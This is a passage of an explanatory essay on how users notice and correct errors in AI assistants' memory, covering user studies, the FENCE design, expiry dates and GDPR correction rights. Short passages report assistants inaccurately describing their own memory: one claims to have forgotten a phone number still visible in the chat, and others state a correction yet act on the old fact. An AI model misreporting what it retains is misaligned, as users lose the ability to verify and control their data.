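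Xu and colleagues also surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some couldn't find the right conversation or the controls for deleting it. Others did nothing because they didn't know what would work. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so the survey doesn't show how common this is.

For some people, correcting every error would be a regular chore. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant reported bad experiences with memory "every three or four days", or about 100 a year. Another described a companion that abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered. The fear may well have been real, so the right correction would have been to teach the companion when not to use the entry, rather than to delete it.

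Some users also want an alternative to deletion. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) suggested blocking certain memories for a while and reactivating them later, because people's feelings about their past can change. A similar control would suit the cyclist with a broken leg, who will probably want the old entry back. Pausing Claude's memory blocks the whole profile, including the entries that are still correct.

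### Whether a correction lasts

Anthropic says that a correction to a topic in Claude's memory applies to every later conversation, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT won't use a deleted saved memory for future personalization. Their help pages don't include figures on how reliably either of these works.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows why a request to forget may not be enough. In one example, a user tells ChatGPT a fact and then asks it to forget, but the information persists. In another, the first two messages of a conversation reveal the user's location, and a model can still infer it from later messages after those two are removed. These examples don't establish how often information survives deletion.

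People who check a correction can't always tell whether it worked. One of Xu and colleagues' participants asked the mock assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for it as a test. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Another participant wasn't sure which action would work, so they deleted both the memories and the conversation, but still wondered whether the AI could use what they had said.

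Asking the assistant what it remembers is also a weak test of a correction. Chao and colleagues found that an assistant can state a change correctly and still act on the old fact. Someone who has corrected their commute can test the change better by opening a new chat and asking for a travel plan, without mentioning bicycles or the correction. One good plan isn't conclusive, since the assistant may retrieve different entries next time, but it is better evidence than the assistant's claim to have forgotten.

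A rigorous test would correct many entries, let the profile update several times, and then compare the assistant's answers to ordinary requests with those it gives to accounts that never held the wrong entries. It should cover changes that users tell the assistant about as well as deletions, because the old chats usually remain after a user reports a change. Grush describes how, when someone's religious beliefs change, the assistant may save the new view but keep the old one, then give answers that mix the two.

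### Why errors go uncorrected

To correct an error, a user has to notice it, trace it to an entry, find a control that can change it, and trust the control enough to use it. As an invented example, a user with a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each step would correct only 24 percent of errors (0.7⁴). Making the control impossible to miss would raise this to 34 percent (0.7³), so a better settings page by itself would still leave most errors uncorrected.

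Errors that leave something out are the hardest to notice. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool that collected research for him to bring only peer-reviewed papers. Later, much of the most useful work on AI and education began to appear as preprints and reports from AI companies. He didn't receive this work for months because the instruction was still in a line of the tool's memory file.

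The tool was doing what he had asked, so it never reported an error. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that it should have found, and at first he thought this showed how well connected he was. Eventually he read the file and found the rule. He warns that asking the tool to list its rules would not have revealed this one.

This is one person's report, and Illingworth had advantages that many users lack. He had written the rule himself, so he could recognize it, and it was in a file he could read. Colleagues also showed him what he was missing. Someone whose assistant has inferred a similar rule from a few requests may have none of these advantages.

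Users can't easily tell from a single answer what their profile has changed. When Wang and colleagues asked a model without memory to suggest five companies someone might like, it included Tesla 93 percent of the time. When real users asked the same question from their own accounts, the figure was 35 percent. Personalization probably explains much of this difference, though a chatbot's app can differ from the underlying model in other ways. A user whose list left out Tesla couldn't have known whether their profile was the reason.

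Users can notice a false memory more easily when the assistant states it in an answer. Grush ran a pretend stock portfolio with an assistant and made clear that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, he asked about real investments, and the assistant told him how much one of his imaginary stocks had gained. He knew that he didn't own it. He might not have noticed the error if the assistant had used the same false entry to judge how much risk he could afford without mentioning it.

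Even when users notice an error, they may leave it uncorrected, as Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users often did. Correcting it interrupts the task, and the benefit may not come until a later conversation.

Users may also fail to trace an error to its source. OpenAI says that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. It also says that "Sources" may not show every factor that shaped an answer. A user who checks both and finds nothing about cycling can't conclude that ChatGPT's memory contains nothing about it. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that wrong assumptions are harder to find than wrong facts that users stated themselves. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT initiated 96 percent of the saved entries, so many users may not know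 which entries to look for.

Google's labels have similar problems. Google warns that Gemini sometimes shows the label "Your saved info" incorrectly, and its *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try" to show which information it used from connected apps. Users can also ask Gemini whether it used past chats, as PhoneArena suggests, but a language model's explanation of why it gave an answer can be plausible and wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that the record of how an assistant used its memory should come from the surrounding software.

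People also have to trust the controls. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees could delete a memory in the app but doubted that the company would delete it from its database. Another had avoided a persistent error by starting over in a completely new environment. Distrust may lead people to withhold information or stop using memory, which prevents some errors but loses the benefit of an accurate profile.

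### Designs that give the system more of the work

Zhang and colleagues propose that an assistant hold each new memory as "pending" until the user accepts, edits or rejects it. Some of their interviewees wanted a warning when new information would replace an old entry. The researchers didn't test these designs, and they point out that more control can tire people.

Approval requests could quickly become a burden. If ChatGPT saved entries at the rate found in Dash and colleagues' study, someone who sent 50 messages a day would have to approve four or five entries daily, and might soon accept them without reading them. The rule for when a question is worth asking suggests asking only about entries that could lead to an action with serious consequences.

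By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users can change this if, for example, they want Claude to remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive, so the user can check the entry while they still remember what they said.

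Xu and colleagues built and tested a design called FENCE, which applies the user's choices automatically. During setup, users choose which of 15 categories to keep out of memory, such as health, finances or emotionally vulnerable remarks. All 15 are selected by default. A language model checks each message, and if it finds a protected category, the software excludes the whole conversation from memory and deletes it after 24 hours. A banner names the category, and the user can keep the conversation or let the assistant remember it.

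The 15 participants tried FENCE as well as the ordinary controls, in varying order, and rated both.

| Measure | Median with ordinary controls | Median with FENCE | Participants who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Understanding of what the assistant remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Trust in how it handles memory | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

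The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in effort was not. Participants liked not having to clean up afterwards, though they had to spend time choosing categories and deciding when to make exceptions. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would still be satisfied after months of use. It also measured people's opinions of the design and didn't test whether their profiles became more accurate.

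The automatic checks make mistakes too. On a separate set of 1,300 messages, the model used in FENCE found 82 percent of the categories that a majority of three researchers had identified. The majority had rejected about a third of the categories the model reported. Even a correct label can lead to the wrong action. One participant noted that an assistant might exclude a fictional character's traumatic history, which a novelist would want it to remember. One sensitive remark can also remove a long conversation full of useful context.

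Keeping sensitive information out of memory can make a profile staler. If an assistant remembers that someone cycles to work but doesn't store health information, it may discard the message about their broken leg and keep the outdated record that they cycle. The same could happen under Claude's default setting. A possible solution is to store only the practical consequence, such as "not cycling at present".

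Expiry dates would help with entries likely to become outdated. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to set a time for deletion, and OpenAI's background synthesis already tries to update entries about dated plans. A yearly review might have caught Illingworth's rule. Deleting a record of an allergy without asking the user would be dangerous, so the system should ask about important entries before they expire.

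Showing which memories an assistant has used may also help. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when they couldn't see what it had stored, but raised it when they could. ChatGPT's "Sources" and Claude's links to past chats both do this. They work best when an entry has added something to the answer. For a filter like Illingworth's, the assistant would also need to report what it had left out, for instance that it had excluded 14 papers because of his rule about peer review.

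### Legal rights over a profile

Dash and colleagues' participants obtained their ChatGPT data through the right of access in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and it defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That definition seems to cover inferred entries, such as "prefers budget hotels", as well as facts the user stated.

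A 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice supports this reading. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, had asked for a copy of his exam script. The court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that the examiner's comments on Nowak's answers were his personal data. The case wasn't about AI, but an assistant's guess about a user's tastes is also an assessment of a person.

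People have already used the right of access to obtain some inferred entries, including some of ChatGPT's guesses in the files that Dash and colleagues studied. Anthropic says that its data exports include everything in Claude's memory. Google lists "personalized insights" among the information it collects through Gemini. It is less clear whether a copy of someone's data would include all of a profile that a background process keeps rewriting, especially the details that ChatGPT's summary omits.

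The right to correction is harder to apply. In Nowak's case, the court said that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. A wrong answer in an exam script is still an accurate record of what the candidate wrote. By the same reasoning, if a user once said they cycle to work but has since stopped, the old chat is still an accurate record of what they said, but a profile entry that gives cycling as their current routine is inaccurate. The user might therefore be entitled to have the entry corrected but not the chat, and the assistant could infer the outdated routine from the chat again.

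Google tells users that the GDPR and some other privacy laws may let them request the correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. They can do this through its help centre or the "Report legal issue" option below a response. A corrected response may not match what Gemini has stored about the user. Google also relies on users' consent for Gemini's memory feature. Users can withdraw that consent at any time, but they then give up the correct entries along with the wrong one.

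Legal requests are also slow. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond, and an agent working from a wrong entry could make many more bookings in that time. The right of access may be more useful for finding entries that the settings page doesn't show, which the user can then try to correct in the product.
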